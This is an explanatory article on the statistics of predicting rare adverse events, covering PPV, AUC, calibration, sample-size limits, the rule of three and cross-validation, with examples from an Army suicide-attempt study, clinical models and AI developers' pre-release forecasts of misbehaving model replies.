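# Predicting rare adverse events from pre-deployment features: limits of discrimination and calibration

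## What it means to forecast a rare harm in advance

Forecasting a rare harm means estimating its probability from what people can measure before it happens. Armies do this for suicide attempts, hospitals for deaths after surgery, and AI developers for dangerous or dishonest replies from their models. Because the harm is rare, even a large dataset contains few examples of it, and most cases that look risky turn out to be harmless.

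In the winter of 2011–2012, one to two months before three US Army brigades left for Afghanistan, researchers surveyed the soldiers about their health, relationships and past. *Pre-deployment predictors of suicide attempt during and after combat deployment* (Zuromski, Bernecker and colleagues, 2020) reports that 103 of the 7,677 soldiers analyzed attempted suicide over a follow-up of up to 30 months. AI companies face a similar forecasting problem before each release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI had unreleased models write new replies to users' past conversations, then used the share of bad replies to forecast how often each model would give such replies in public use.

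### The parts of a forecast

Both forecasts start from baseline features, which are measurements taken before the period in which the harm may occur. When that period is a soldier's tour or an AI system's release, they are usually called pre-deployment features. The soldiers' features included age, marital status and recent mental health treatment, while an AI model's are mostly its replies during testing. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) insist in *Developing clinical prediction models* that a model use only information available at the moment of prediction. This rules out combat exposure during a tour, which may well be related to later suicide attempts but isn't known when the brigade departs.

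The event is one occurrence of the harm, and events can be hard to count. Of the 103 soldiers who attempted suicide, 48 reported it only in later surveys and 33 appear only in administrative records, so a study that relied on the records alone would have found 55. In the AI forecasts, the event is a single reply that a grader (another AI model, given written instructions) marks as misbehaviour. A "case" is therefore a person in the Army study and one reply in OpenAI's.

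The event rate, also called the base rate or prevalence, is the share of cases in which the event occurs during follow-up. It is hard to interpret without knowing how long follow-up lasted. The soldiers' rate of 1.3% over 30 months, for example, is roughly half a percent a year.

A prediction model turns the baseline features of each case into a risk score, usually a probability. Acting on the scores also requires a threshold. Cases at or above it are flagged for an intervention, and the others are left alone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on how much harm a missed event and a false alarm would each do. Setting it at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each one given to a person who would have had the event.

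### Hits and false alarms

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases will have the event, a rate of 1%. A model flags the 500 cases with the highest scores, which include 30 of the 100 that will have the event.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 9,430 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Three measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of all events that fall among the flagged cases: 30 of 100, or 30%.
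- Specificity is the share of cases without the event that the model leaves unflagged: 9,430 of 9,900, or about 95%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that go on to have the event: 30 of 500, or 6%.

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the forecast. A doctor or commander knows only whether a person was flagged, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a flagged person will have the adverse event.

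The model in the table has some skill. It catches 30 events by flagging 500 cases, whereas flagging 500 at random would catch about five. But it misses another 70 events and raises nearly 16 false alarms for every one it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags. To reach one soldier in danger, it may be reasonable to make 16 unneeded phone calls, but perhaps not to wrongly hold 16 soldiers back from a tour. Zuromski and colleagues make this argument about their own model's low PPV, which they think is tolerable if the intervention is cheap and carries little risk.

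Accuracy, the share of all cases a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide to how well it predicts rare events. The model in the table gets 9,460 of 10,000 cases right (94.6%), while a model that never flags anyone gets 9,900 right (99%) but misses all 100 events. The rarer the event, the more accurate a model can be by calling everyone low risk.

### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that will have the event above cases that will not. Unlike the figures so far, it does not depend on a threshold. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen event case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event case. The 10,000 cases above contain 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.75 would mean that the model orders about 742,500 of them correctly. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5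 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm share (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. Many medical papers call the AUC the C statistic.

Some researchers advise against using the AUC for rare events because a model can have a high AUC and still have a very low PPV. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider the AUC misleading. They argue that it legitimately measures how well the scores separate events from non-events, and that the consequences of mistakes belong in a separate calculation. But they concede that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

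Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. A model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse. To illustrate this, we can compare three ways of assigning risks to 1,000 cases, of which 10 will have the event. The number of events each one predicts is the sum of the individual risks it assigns.

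| Scores | Risk for the 10 event cases | Risk for the other 990 | Events predicted | Events observed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 90% | 50% | 504 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Inflated, divided by 100 | 0.9% | 0.5% | about 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Average risk for everyone | 1% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

The inflated scores rank every case with an event above every case without one, but they predict fifty times as many events as occur. Dividing every score by 100 keeps the ranking the same, so the AUC stays at 1, but the scores now predict only half the events. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with a real ovarian cancer model. If its predicted risks were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery, yet the AUC would not change. Giving everyone the average risk is correct on average but doesn't help in choosing between people.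 Every pair is then tied, and because ties count as half, the AUC is 0.5.

Agreement on average is the weakest form of calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, set out a ladder of four levels:

- Mean calibration compares the average predicted risk with the event rate. The ratio of observed to expected events expresses the same comparison as one number.
- Weak calibration asks in addition whether the predictions spread out by the right amount. The calibration slope measures this, with a target of 1. A slope below 1 means that the high risks are too high and the low risks too low, the usual mark of a model that has fitted noise.
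- Moderate calibration requires predicted and observed frequencies to match at every level of risk, as in the "10 in 100" example.
- Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of features, which the same paper calls utopian.

Calibration errors can change how many people are treated without changing the AUC. The 2019 paper cites a test of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would have selected.

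Researchers sometimes combine discrimination and calibration into one number, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). A perfect score is 0. When events are rare, the Brier score makes weak predictions look good, as accuracy does. At an event rate of 1%, predicting 1% for everyone gives a score of about 0.01.

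### Which cases, or how many

A forecast of a rare harm can predict which cases will have the event or how often the event will occur overall. The AUC applies only to forecasts of cases, because it measures how well a forecast ranks them, and a forecast of an overall rate contains no ranking. Comparing the predicted rate with the rate that later occurs shows how accurate a rate forecast was. If a developer predicts two bad replies per 100,000 and users receive six, the forecast was too low by a factor of three.

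The Army study forecasts individual cases by scoring each soldier. Deployment simulation, described by Williams and colleagues, forecasts rates: it estimates how common a type of misbehaviour will be across all conversations, without trying to identify which ones. An army needs a rate to decide how many clinicians to send with a brigade, but it needs a ranking to decide which soldiers to offer help. For an AI developer, the decision to release a model covers all its future conversations at once, so a rate is the natural forecast to use. A developer who wants to hold back individual replies for review needs a ranking.

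If a model's individual risks are right on average (mean calibration), their sum is a good forecast of the number of events, so a well-calibrated model of cases also gives a rate. But even an exactly correct rate gives no information about who is at risk, as the last row of the small table shows. A good AUC is also no evidence that a model's predicted total will be close to the actual number of events.

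### Old cases and new ones

Models perform better on the data used to develop them than on new cases, because fitting captures chance patterns in the sample along with lasting ones. This difference in performance is called optimism. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using the records of 20,207 injured patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built models from four real predictors and ten that they knew to be noise. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. When they fitted models to small samples and scored them on those same samples, the AUCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were too high on average. Death was not rare in these data, so a sample of 200 patients would contain about 30 deaths, compared with two at an event rate of 1%.

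Internal validation estimates performance on new cases from the same population, using only the development data. The usual method is cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. External validation tests a fixed model on people, places or periods that played no part in building it. Writers use these terms inconsistently for tests on later cases. Efthimiou and colleagues list a split of the development data by date as internal validation, while others call any test on a later period external. The label matters less than whether the later cases influenced the model.

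Internal validation can remove optimism, but it cannot detect a peculiarity shared by the whole data set. A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found that AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested models on outside patients, and that only a third of the studies had done such a test. Internal and external results differ even more for calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that the average predicted risk matches the event rate as a matter of course at internal validation, so this check cannot show that a model will predict far too many events elsewhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that even one good external result does not establish that a model will work at the next hospital or in the next year.

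### What each kind of evidence can establish

Several kinds of evidence support claims about the limits of such forecasts, and each is more useful for some questions than for others. A mathematical derivation holds for every data set that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show whether data from a given army or AI model meet them. In a simulation, researchers generate the data themselves, so they can compare an estimate with the true value. In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) created 1,000 small data sets for each of twelve scenarios and checked every estimate against the model's performance on 100,000 new cases. This procedure can expose a faulty validation method, at least under conditions like those simulated. A cohort study, which measures people and then follows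 them, shows how well baseline features ranked the people in that cohort by risk. Only a test on later or different people shows whether the ranking and the probabilities remain accurate in a new setting.

Researchers can send an AI model the same query thousands of times, an experiment they cannot run with soldiers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* to measure a query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a harmful reply. Such an experiment can measure this probability precisely for the tested queries, but it does not show how often real users will send similar ones. An evaluation may also cover only thousands of queries, while a released model may handle billions a day. Observing real use after release is the only direct way to check a forecast rate, but the result still depends on how well the detector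 identifies harmful replies. Williams and colleagues counted misbehaviour with automated graders that they describe as validated but possibly imperfect. They excluded business customers' traffic and conversations with file attachments, so their realised rates most directly describe the rest of ChatGPT's use.

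## What probability theory allows: event rate, spread of risk and number of events

However good a model is, the low event rate of a rare harm limits the share of its flags that can be correct, and the differences in risk between cases limit how well it can rank them. The number of events in the data limits how precisely researchers can measure how well it does so. If testing finds no events, it can give only an upper bound on the event rate. The algebra behind these limits is exact, but many of the worked numbers assume that scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, which real scores do only roughly.

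### Event rate and PPV

Bayes' rule gives PPV in terms of sensitivity, specificity and the event rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [sensitivity × event rate + false-alarm share × (1 − event rate)]

The false-alarm share is one minus specificity. Everything in the square brackets adds up to the share of all cases that the model flags, which gives a shorter form:

PPV = sensitivity × event rate ÷ share flagged

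Because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, PPV cannot exceed the event rate divided by the share flagged. If a hospital flags 1% of its patients for a complication that affects 1 in 1,000, at least nine in ten of the flagged patients will not develop it, even if the model ranks patients perfectly by risk.

The AUC does not appear in either formula, so linking it to PPV takes an assumption about the scores. Suppose they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 for non-events and on a higher value, d, for events. The difference between a random event's score and a random non-event's score is then normal too, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

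AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.80 requires a d of 1.19.

Now take a million cases at an event rate of 1 in 1,000, which makes 1,000 events and 999,000 non-events. Set the threshold so that 1% of the non-events pass it. That threshold lies at 2.33 and produces 9,990 false alarms. With d at 1.19, it is 1.14 standard deviations above the average event score, and 12.8% of events score that high. The model therefore flags 128 events along with the 9,990 non-events, and its PPV is 128 ÷ 10,118, or about 1.3%. The same steps give the figures for better models:

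| AUC | d | Sensitivity | Events flagged | Non-events flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 12.8% | 128 | 9,990 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50.0% | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83.2% | 832 | 9,990 | 7.7% |

Even at an AUC of 0.99, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. A stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of non-events raises PPV to 2.8% at an AUC of 0.80 and to 37% at 0.99, but lowers sensitivity to 2.9% and 58%, respectively.

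The relation is easier to use in odds. The odds of the event after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm share. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that for half of all flags to be right, this ratio must reach 9 at an event rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. At 1 in 1,000 the same formula gives 999. The paper examines the tools US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. These tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6, but at a violent re-arrest rate of 3% a flag needs a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time.

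Better calibration does not remove this limit. Pollanen proves that recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the likelihood ratio at every matching threshold, because the model still flags the same people. The word "wall" is a little too strong, though, because the ratio depends on the threshold. A modest model can have a high PPV or detect a useful share of the events, but not both. In the normal example, a model with an AUC of 0.80 can reach a likelihood ratio of 99 if the threshold is high enough, but it then detects only about one event in 800.

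Psychologists were discussing this problem in the 1950s, when Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent behaviour. Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) then set the standard that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. This requires a PPV above 50%, because, compared with calling everyone low risk, each correct flag adds one correct decision and each false alarm takes one away. Meehl and Rosen complained that the standard was hard to check because base rates were virtually never published. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they also noticed colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its PPV, which in the last row of the table would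 mean mistaking 7.7% for 83%.

Meehl and Rosen's standard counts correct decisions, which gives a missed suicide the same weight as an unneeded phone call, so a model can fail it and still be worth using. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that raising a 1% risk even to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of 11. But they argue that knowing a patient's risk is 5–10% instead of 1% may be informative alongside a clinical assessment, since it can prompt inexpensive measures such as safety planning. A model's usefulness depends heavily on the setting. According to calculations in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, the likelihood ratios typical of such models, 6 to 10, give a PPV of 11–17% at an event rate of 2% but at most 0.1% at the general population's suicide rate.

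### AUC or the precision-recall curve

If the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, a change in the event rate changes the PPV but not the AUC. At a fixed threshold, the model with an AUC of 0.95 has a PPV of 4.8% at an event rate of 1 in 1,000, 34% at 1 in 100 and 85% at 1 in 10. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the AUC a poor measure for rare events.

The area under the precision-recall curve is an alternative to the AUC, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The precision-recall curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Random ranking gives a precision-recall area equal to the event rate, whereas its AUC is 0.5 at any event rate.

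Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when non-events far outnumber events, because readers misinterpret specificity. They compare two data sets of 20 cases, one with 10 events and one with 5. Sensitivity and specificity are 0.6 in both, but precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), which forecasts wars, also calls the ROC curve generally inappropriate for rare events. *EventGPT* (2026), which predicts the behaviour of bank customers, reports the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves because a ranking can have a high ROC area and still place mostly non-events near the top.

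Defenders of the AUC accept these examples but draw a different conclusion from them. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 cases, at event-to-non-event ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's typical AUC was the same at every ratio, while its precision-recall area changed greatly. The same point on an ROC curve corresponded to a PPV of 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* demonstrates this more simply by including every non-event three times, which left the ROC curve unchanged and lowered the precision-recall curve.

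Critics of the AUC object that the ROC curve does not show this drop in PPV. Richardson and colleagues reply that no information is missing, because anyone can calculate PPV from a point on the ROC curve and the event rate. They add that areas under precision-recall curves are not comparable between data sets with different event rates, and that subtracting the event rate or dividing by it does not make them comparable.

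*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice between the AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter most, rather than on how rare the event is. Suppose a model ranks a non-event just above an event. Swapping the two raises the AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more when they are near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits tasks such as choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. For cancer screening, where a missed case is the worst error, the paper recommends the AUC because the mistakes that matter are lower in the ranking.

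They also warn against relying on the precision-recall area when groups have different event rates. They simulated two groups, with event rates of 5% and 1%. Choosing changes to the ranking by precision-recall area favoured the higher-rate group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, worsened the ranking within the lower-rate group. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both. Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is better for rare events, and 167 of those cited no support for the claim.

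When only the top of the ranking matters, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, calculated over the thresholds that flag at most, for example, 10% of non-events. In their simulations, it separated two classifiers with equal full AUCs but different skill at the top, and it did not change with the event rate. *Resolving power* (2023) recommends the precision-recall area for describing the chosen model but the AUC for choosing it, because the AUC usually separates models more sharply at around 10,000 cases.

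Both sides agree on the arithmetic, and McDermott and colleagues are right that a low event rate alone is no reason to prefer either the area under the ROC curve (AUC) or the area under the precision-recall curve. But critics of AUC are right that readers often take a high value to mean that most flags are correct. The remedy is to report PPV and sensitivity at the threshold people will use, together with the event rate, since neither area provides that information.

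### How much risk differs between cases

A high AUC requires both a good model and cases that differ in risk. If every patient on a ward had exactly a 1% risk, who had the event would be random, and a model could exceed an AUC of 0.5 only by luck.

For rare events, a short derivation shows how much spread a given AUC requires. Take a calibrated model whose predicted log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are normally distributed across cases, with standard deviation s. When risks are small, risk and odds are almost equal, so a case with log-odds x has a risk of about eˣ. Cases with high log-odds are therefore over-represented among the events in proportion to eˣ. Multiplying a normal curve by eˣ and rescaling it gives another normal curve with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by s². The non-events are nearly the whole population and keep the original curve. The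 difference between a random event and a random non-event then has mean s² and standard deviation s√2, so:

AUC = Φ(s² ÷ s√2) = Φ(s ÷ √2)

An AUC of 0.80 requires an s of 1.19, and an AUC of 0.95 requires an s of 2.33. Both values imply large differences in risk between people. The odds of the event for a person one standard deviation above the median are about 11 times those for a person one standard deviation below it when s is 1.19, and about 105 times when s is 2.33.

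Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the same formula from a different assumption, that a single risk factor is normally distributed with equal variance among people with and without the event. The AUC is then Φ(σβ ÷ √2), which does not include the event rate. Here σ is the factor's standard deviation and β is the increase in log-odds per unit, so σβ corresponds to s.

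Austin and Steyerberg tested the formula in 1,600 simulated scenarios in which the factor was normally distributed in the whole population instead. It was very accurate until the AUC reached about 0.8 to 0.9. They also tested it on models predicting death within 30 days among 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario. For a model with more than 30 features, the formula gave an AUC of 0.855, and the actual AUC was 0.853. The error was larger for age alone (0.790 against an actual 0.759), probably because age was further from a normal distribution.

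A model's AUC therefore depends partly on the population. The same model, with the same effects, will have a higher AUC among people who differ widely than among people who are much alike. An army that screens out its highest-risk recruits may lower the AUC of any model it later applies to the rest, even if the model's predictions for them are as accurate as before. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse, taking published AUCs with and without a marker from medical imaging to estimate how much of the spread in risk the marker explains.

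When s describes the true risks instead of a model's estimates, the formula gives an upper limit on discrimination, because on average no ranking can beat ranking by true risk. The limit is lower for forecasts made in advance, because some of what determines the risk has not happened yet. Suppose log-risk is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one determined by baseline features and the other by later events such as combat or divorce. Averaging over the unknown later part multiplies everyone's baseline risk by the same constant, so only the baseline part can affect the ranking.

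If the total s is 2.33, a predictor with complete information could reach an AUC of 0.95. If the baseline features account for half of the variance, their s is 2.33 ÷ √2, or about 1.64, and the highest possible AUC falls to Φ(1.64 ÷ √2), about 0.88. If they account for a quarter, it falls to about 0.79. The drop from 0.95 to 0.88 halves the PPV in the earlier example, from 4.8% to 2.4%.

Nobody can directly observe the true spread of risk among people, because each person goes through follow-up once and either has the event or does not. The split between baseline and later causes in this example is therefore an assumption. A low AUC could mean that the model is poor or that the ceiling on AUC is low, and a better algorithm or a larger sample helps only if the model is poor. New features can raise the ceiling if they capture some of the risk that the old ones missed.

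### How many events the test data contain

A measured AUC is itself an estimate and would vary from one sample to the next. The usual gauge of this variation is the standard error, and a range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate makes a 95% confidence interval. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUC (A), the number of events (n) and the number of non-events (m):

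SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n × m)

Q₁ is the probability that two random events both outrank one random non-event, and Q₂ is the probability that one random event outranks two random non-events. Both depend only slightly on the shape of the score distributions, so Hanley and McNeil use the simple approximations Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). For AUCs of 0.8 or more, the approximations give slightly larger standard errors than normally distributed scores would.

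When non-events vastly outnumber events, the term with m dominates the top of the fraction, and m then cancels:

SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²) ÷ n

At an AUC of 0.75, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625, so the standard error depends only on the number of events, n, and is about the square root of 0.080 ÷ n.

| Events | Standard error at AUC 0.75 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.052 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
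| 103 | 0.028 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

The Army survey of three brigades has the number of events shown in the third row. Its 780,122 pairs of one soldier who attempted suicide and one who did not provide less information than that total suggests, because every pair includes one of the same 103 soldiers who attempted suicide. With 100 events, increasing the number of non-events from 100 to 1,000 lowers the standard error from 0.034 to 0.029, and increasing it to a million lowers the standard error only to 0.028. Halving the standard error takes four times as many events.

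The formula agrees reasonably well with simulation. For an AUC of 0.65 and 100 events among 10,000 cases, *Resolving power* reports a simulated 95% interval of 0.596 to 0.702, while the formula gives 0.591 to 0.709. With only 10 events, a symmetric interval is much less reliable. Hanley and McNeil note that estimates of the AUC are skewed towards 0.5, especially when the true AUC is close to 1.

Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that researchers need 176 events and 176 non-events for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Scoring both models on the same cases reduces the number needed. Finding useful features also takes more data when events are rare, which is the other half of Fanshawe and Fazel's "double whammy". If half of the population has a risk factor that doubles a 1% risk, a study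 needs more than 5,000 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect, or more than 14,000 if one person in ten has the factor.

These calculations assume that cases are independent. Several records from one person, or several replies to one query, carry less information than the same number of unrelated cases. *EventGPT* used simulated data with twelve correlated records per bank customer. The standard error of the AUC was 0.010 when the records were treated as independent and 0.013 when they were grouped by customer. In simulated data with strongly correlated records, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) found that confidence intervals for accuracy contained the true value 84% of the time when they ignored the correlation and 94% of the time when they allowed for it.

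The number of events similarly limits forecasts of an overall rate. If rare events occur independently, the standard error of their count is about the square root of the count. A rate based on 100 events therefore has a standard error of about 10% of its value, and one based on 10 events about 32%, whether the events came from a thousand cases or a million.

### Testing that finds no events

The square-root rule fails when the count is zero, because it would put the uncertainty at zero as well. A clean test is still informative, since a high event rate would probably have produced at least one event. If each of N independent trials has probability p of producing the event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

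(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule is accurate even for fairly small tests. With 20 trials, the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%. With 1,000 trials, both are about 0.3%.

If an AI developer checks 10,000 replies and finds no misbehaviour, a rate as high as 3 in 10,000 is still compatible with that result. At that rate, a model that writes ten million replies a day would misbehave 3,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer cannot tell from this test. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in a million would take three million replies with no misbehaviour. After N clean replies, claiming a rate below 3 ÷ N requires a further assumption, such as that the tested queries show a pattern researchers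 can extrapolate.

The same formula gives the chance that a test will reveal a problem at all. The probability of at least one event in N trials is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about 1 − e^(−Np). For misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies:

| Replies tested | Expected events | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |

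Testing as many replies as it takes, on average, to produce one event still misses the problem more than a third of the time.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to produce the event. The assumption holds even if some queries are far more likely than others to provoke misbehaviour, as long as testers draw a fresh query at random for each trial from the population they care about. Then p is the average probability of misbehaviour over all queries in that population.

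Reusing queries breaks the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 replies by sending 100 queries 100 times each, and sees no misbehaviour. If misbehaviour depended entirely on the query, the test would contain only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate would be 3% instead of 0.03%. If the query made no difference, the bound would stay at 0.03%. Most real tests fall somewhere in between, and a result with no misbehaviour cannot show where. Near-copies of one query cause the same problem, as do soldiers who share a unit and its experiences.

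Retesting can break the assumption too. A developer who finds a failure, corrects the model and reruns the same queries will probably get a clean result, but those queries no longer represent the untried ones. The rule of three is also unreliable when the test samples the wrong population, for example when users write kinds of queries that the testers never sampled. It also applies only to events that somebody notices. If a grader catches half of all misbehaving replies, a clean test of N replies gives an upper bound of 6 ÷ N, twice the bound from the rule.

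## Simulations and proofs about cross-validation

The usual standard error of the AUC applies to a finished model scored on new cases, but researchers with few events can seldom set cases aside for testing. If the Army team had set aside a third of its 103 events, it would have had about 69 left for fitting, and the test would have given an AUC with a standard error of about 0.05. Cross-validation and the bootstrap instead use every case for both fitting and testing. Some versions work acceptably with only 15 to 25 events, but others can make a useless model look good or a reasonable one look worse than chance.

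### What k-fold cross-validation estimates

K-fold cross-validation has five steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into k groups of about equal size, called folds. Researchers usually choose five or ten.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model on the other k − 1.
3. Use that model to score the cases in the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
5. Combine the results into one estimate of performance.

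Researchers then fit the final model on all the cases and don't test it. The performance estimate comes from k other models, each trained on (k − 1)/k of the data. With ten folds and a data set like the Army's, each model would be trained on about 6,909 soldiers and 93 suicide attempts, instead of 7,677 and 103. Models trained on less data usually perform slightly worse, so cross-validation tends to slightly underestimate the final model's performance.

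Ten-fold cross-validation usually underestimates a model's performance only slightly. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, calculate this bias for logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an event from a weighted sum of the features. When the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of cases, the k-fold estimate converges on the performance of a model with k/(k − 1) times as many predictors per case. With ten folds, the resulting error in AUC was between −0.001 and −0.006 in the ten settings they examined.

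Even apart from the smaller training sets, cross-validation gives less information about the final model than its users tend to assume. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish a fitted model's error on new cases from the average error of all the models that the same method would produce from other samples of the same size. They prove that, for linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average more accurately. In this setting, once the features are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Cross-validating on new outcomes drawn for the same people would therefore be just as informative about the original model.

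The proof covers only linear regression, and the difference becomes negligible when cases far outnumber features. But *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction for the AUC. A cross-validated AUC of 0.75 is best read as the AUC this method typically reaches with this much data. A model trained on an unlucky sample may be worse, and the cross-validation result may hardly show it.

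The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow. They treat the errors on different cases as independent, although each case helps fit the models that score the others. Bates and colleagues simulated data sets of 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals designed to miss the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to work as intended. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that one run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of its own variance, so no formula can fully correct the intervals from a single run. Bates and colleagues instead estimate the variance by cross-validating on many subsamples. Cai and colleagues' bootstrap method is faster and also works for the AUC.

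### Pooling scores or averaging AUCs

The Brier score is an average over single cases, so combining the folds is simple. The AUC compares cases with one another, so there are two ways to calculate it across folds. Pooling puts the scores from all the folds into one list and calculates a single AUC. Averaging calculates an AUC within each fold and takes the mean.

Pooling compares scores from different models. If one model gives slightly higher risks overall than another, a case's rank depends partly on which model scored it. These differences between models bias the pooled AUC as well as adding noise, because they are related to the outcomes. A fold that happens to contain many events leaves fewer events for training, so the model that scores that fold is fitted to a lower event rate and predicts lower risks. Events therefore tend to get lower scores than they should, and the pooled AUC is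 too low.

Averaging the folds' AUCs avoids this bias because it compares only cases that the same model scored. However, a fold without events has no AUC, and if 10 events fall at random into ten folds, three or four folds will typically have none. Stratification spreads the events evenly, but each fold then contains only one event, and the fold's AUC is the share of its non-events that rank below that event. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, warn that averaging gives highly variable estimates in small data sets. Averaging also provides no overall ranking of the cases, so researchers cannot use it to draw an ROC curve.

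Stratification helps pooling too, since it keeps the event rate nearly equal across training sets. It does not remove other differences between the models.

### Leaving out one case at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every case its own fold. It appeals to researchers with few events because each model trains on nearly all the data and the result does not depend on a random split. But AUC can't be computed from a single case, so researchers must pool the scores across folds, and the bias from pooling is largest in this setting.

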